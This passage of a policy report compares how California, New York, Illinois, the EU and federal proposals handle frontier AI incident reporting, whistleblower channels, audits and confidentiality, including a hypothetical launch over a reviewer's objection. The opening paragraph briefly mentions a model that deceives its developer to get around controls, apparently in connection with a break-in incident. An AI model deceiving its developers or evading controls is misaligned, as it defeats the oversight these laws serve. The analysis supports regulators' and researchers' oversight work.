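In California, developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, but the definition is narrow. It covers deaths and injuries from stolen or uncontrolled models, and catastrophes that seriously harm more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, so OpenAI's duty to report a similar incident would depend on the deception clause, and its lawyers could argue either way.

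SB 53 helps directors more than the state. Large developers must let employees who assess or manage severe risks report dangers and violations anonymously. The employee gets monthly updates on the investigation. At least once a quarter, the company must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except anyone a report accuses.

Unlike Anthropic's own channel, the legal channel also covers substantial dangers that involve no rule violation. At OpenAI, the reports should reach Zico Kolter, chair of the Safety and Security Committee, because he is entitled to the safety information that the corporation's directors receive.

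An employee can also go to the attorney general or a federal authority. If the company punishes them for it, they only have to show that the disclosure probably contributed to the punishment. The company then has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway. That would help a reviewer who was removed from a safety committee and had no written proof of the reason.

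### New York's weaker final version

New York's original bill went further and would have let the attorney general read a developer's unredacted safety protocol, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it. She thought it imposed broad duties without enough detail, and on 27 March 2026 she signed amendments that bring it close to California's law (Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026)).

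The amended text of the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) no longer includes the right to the unredacted protocol. Developers will send summaries of internal-use risks to a new office in the Department of Financial Services every three months, unless the office agrees to another schedule. They must report critical incidents within 72 hours. They must also describe "in detail" how they handle risks, wording that California's law does not include.

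The office can make rules requiring developers to report or publish more, where this would help safety and transparency. It could use that power to ask for parts of the approval record. No one knows yet whether it will, since the law does not take effect until 1 January 2027.

The amended Act has no whistleblower section. New York's general labour law protects employees who report a substantial danger to public safety, but it does not require a developer to set up an anonymous channel or to pass reports to directors.

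### Illinois's annual audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's AI safety law on 6 July 2026. Illinois is the first state to require an independent audit, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Cooley (2026) describes the law as a shift from making companies document their procedures to making them show that the procedures work.

From 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to hire an auditor every year to check whether the developer has followed its framework and the Act's other transparency rules. The auditor may see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including the unredacted versions of published documents. In the audit report, the auditor must describe any material departures from the rules, assess the company's internal controls, and state whether the senior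 staff in charge have enough authority.

Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and send it to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. Both offices can ask for access to the report, but the Act allows redactions then too. A private auditor paid by the developer can therefore read more than the officials who enforce the law. Yet the Act also exempts unredacted audit reports in the state's possession from public records requests, so its drafters evidently expected officials to obtain them.

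Illinois copied California's anonymous channel, including the quarterly reports to directors, and also lets employees take their concerns to the emergency agency. The Act keeps employees' reports out of public records if they were made "under Section 30", but the whistleblower rules are in Section 20, which seems to be a drafting error. A court would probably read the clause as the legislature intended, but a nervous employee might prefer to wait for a correction before reporting.

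### Federal law

Congress had not passed a comparable law when Pritzker signed Illinois's, and he blamed special interests for the inaction, according to Capitol News Illinois. Mills reports that on 24 September, Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill that would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day.

In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, but a court could strike one down. Crowell & Moring also describe a federal order that sets up a voluntary regime for frontier models and lets the director of the National Security Agency decide how much computing power brings a model under it.

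The states have prepared for federal rules in different ways. California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government. California and New York may let developers report incidents under an equivalent federal standard instead of the state's own. Illinois would accept compliance with a federal standard in place of its whole Act, but only if that standard includes an equally strict independent audit.

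### A launch over a reviewer's objection

Suppose a company that has signed the EU's Code launches Model X in all four places in March 2028. Its safety group votes five to one for release. The dissenting reviewer writes a two-page memo arguing that the test of the biological safeguards was too easy because the attackers gave up after a day. An executive reads the memo and approves the launch. The company truthfully states in its public report that the safeguards passed.

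In the EU, officials would receive the Model Report at launch. It must describe how the company made its decision, but "the safety group recommended release and management agreed" might well be enough. An expert at the AI Office could notice from the test results that the attackers had only a day. The office could then request every written opinion on the release, and the company would have to produce the memo or risk a fine. Officials wouldn't need to suspect that a memo exists, because they could make the same request of every developer after every major launch.

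California would receive nothing directly about the launch, because the quarterly summaries it gets cover only internal use. The company must not make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but omitting one reviewer's opinion from a summary would probably not break that rule. The state might never learn of the memo unless the reviewer reported it.

SB 53 protects a report to the attorney general if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" or that it has broken the Act. A test that was too short may not amount to either. The internal channel requires only a good-faith belief. The directors would receive the reviewer's complaint through that channel within about three months, but with only six people in the group, they could easily guess who had sent it.

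The result in New York would be much the same, except that the RAISE Act gives the reviewer no such channel. The Financial Services office could change this with a rule requiring developers to report written objections to a release. Without that rule, the office might never learn of the memo either.

In Illinois, the auditor could read the memo but might have to argue for access. The audit checks compliance with the company's own framework. If the framework says executives must answer written objections, the auditor clearly needs to see them. If it doesn't mention objections, the company could say the auditor doesn't need the memo. An auditor who read it would have to report it only if it revealed a material departure from the rules, and the company could then redact the passage if it contained trade secrets or sensitive details about the safeguards. The report could arrive a year after the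 launch.

None of the four regulators would be certain to receive the memo unasked. Only the EU has a clear right to demand it.

### Trade secrets and security

Developers have good reasons not to send approval records to several governments. A competitor who obtained a full record would learn which training methods and tests work, and an attacker would learn where the safeguards are weak. If every large developer sent its records to the same agency, hackers could get them all by breaking into that agency.

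The states limit the risk of leaks mainly by collecting very little. Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why. California and Illinois restrict the internal-use summaries to officials who need to know, New York has a similar rule, and all three exempt the summaries from public records laws. These protections make a leak less likely and less harmful, but a state that has collected only summaries can't verify them.

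The EU accepts more of the danger because its officials receive unredacted reports. They have a legal duty to keep the reports confidential, but that won't stop a hacker, so the EU will have to protect its files about as well as the developers protect theirs.

Illinois lets a developer require its auditor to read documents on the developer's premises and forbid copying or even note-taking. As a compromise, state inspectors could work the same way, which would let them read everything while storing almost nothing. Gomez and colleagues suggest similar arrangements for internal auditors, such as a secure room and access that expires. The state could also keep a salted hash of each record to detect later changes.

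A ban on notes would damage the audit, though. Auditors have to explain their methods and describe what they reviewed, which is hard to do from memory after reading thousands of pages. Without notes, nobody could check their work later either. An AI auditor could instead leave the notes in a locked room at the company, provided the company could not alter or destroy them.

### Can regulators cope with the records?

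California and Illinois assigned oversight to agencies that mostly plan for earthquakes, floods and other emergencies. Sending approval records to people who can't interpret them would achieve little. The regulators supervising Silicon Valley Bank had plenty of information and still acted too late.

The number of records is manageable for now. Crowell & Moring cite projections that about 30 models will exceed the 10²⁶ threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. If an examiner needed two weeks for each record and worked 45 weeks a year, two examiners could read 30 records a year and nine could read 200. Modified versions of models would add to the work. Nine examiners would cost $2.7 million a year at $300,000 each, or about half a percent of the revenue of the smallest company covered. New York and Illinois already charge large developers for the cost of running their laws.

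Finding nine suitable people would be harder than paying them, since AI companies want the same experts. Illinois avoids having to find them by making developers hire the auditors, who must employ or contract with people who understand the safety of frontier models. The Act forbids financial interests between auditor and developer and any payment that depends on the audit's result. But the developer still chooses the auditor and can switch to another the next year, which gives the auditor a reason to please the developer. The state could remove that reason by assigning the auditors and billing the developers.

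Regulators could also start with the parts of the record that take less expertise to assess. Gomez and colleagues rate audits of governance, such as who can approve a release and how staff raise concerns, as cheaper than audits of the models and less likely to delay a launch. Findings from governance audits also stay valid for longer. An examiner from New York's Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers, could probably tell whether an executive had answered a reviewer's objection, and call in a specialist to judge the quality of the answer.

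New York could begin by requiring developers to state, for each major launch, how many reviewers objected in writing. The number would be quick to read and would reveal no trade secrets. A company that reported a false number could face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation. The office would know which files to request, but it would still need a right to read the objections.
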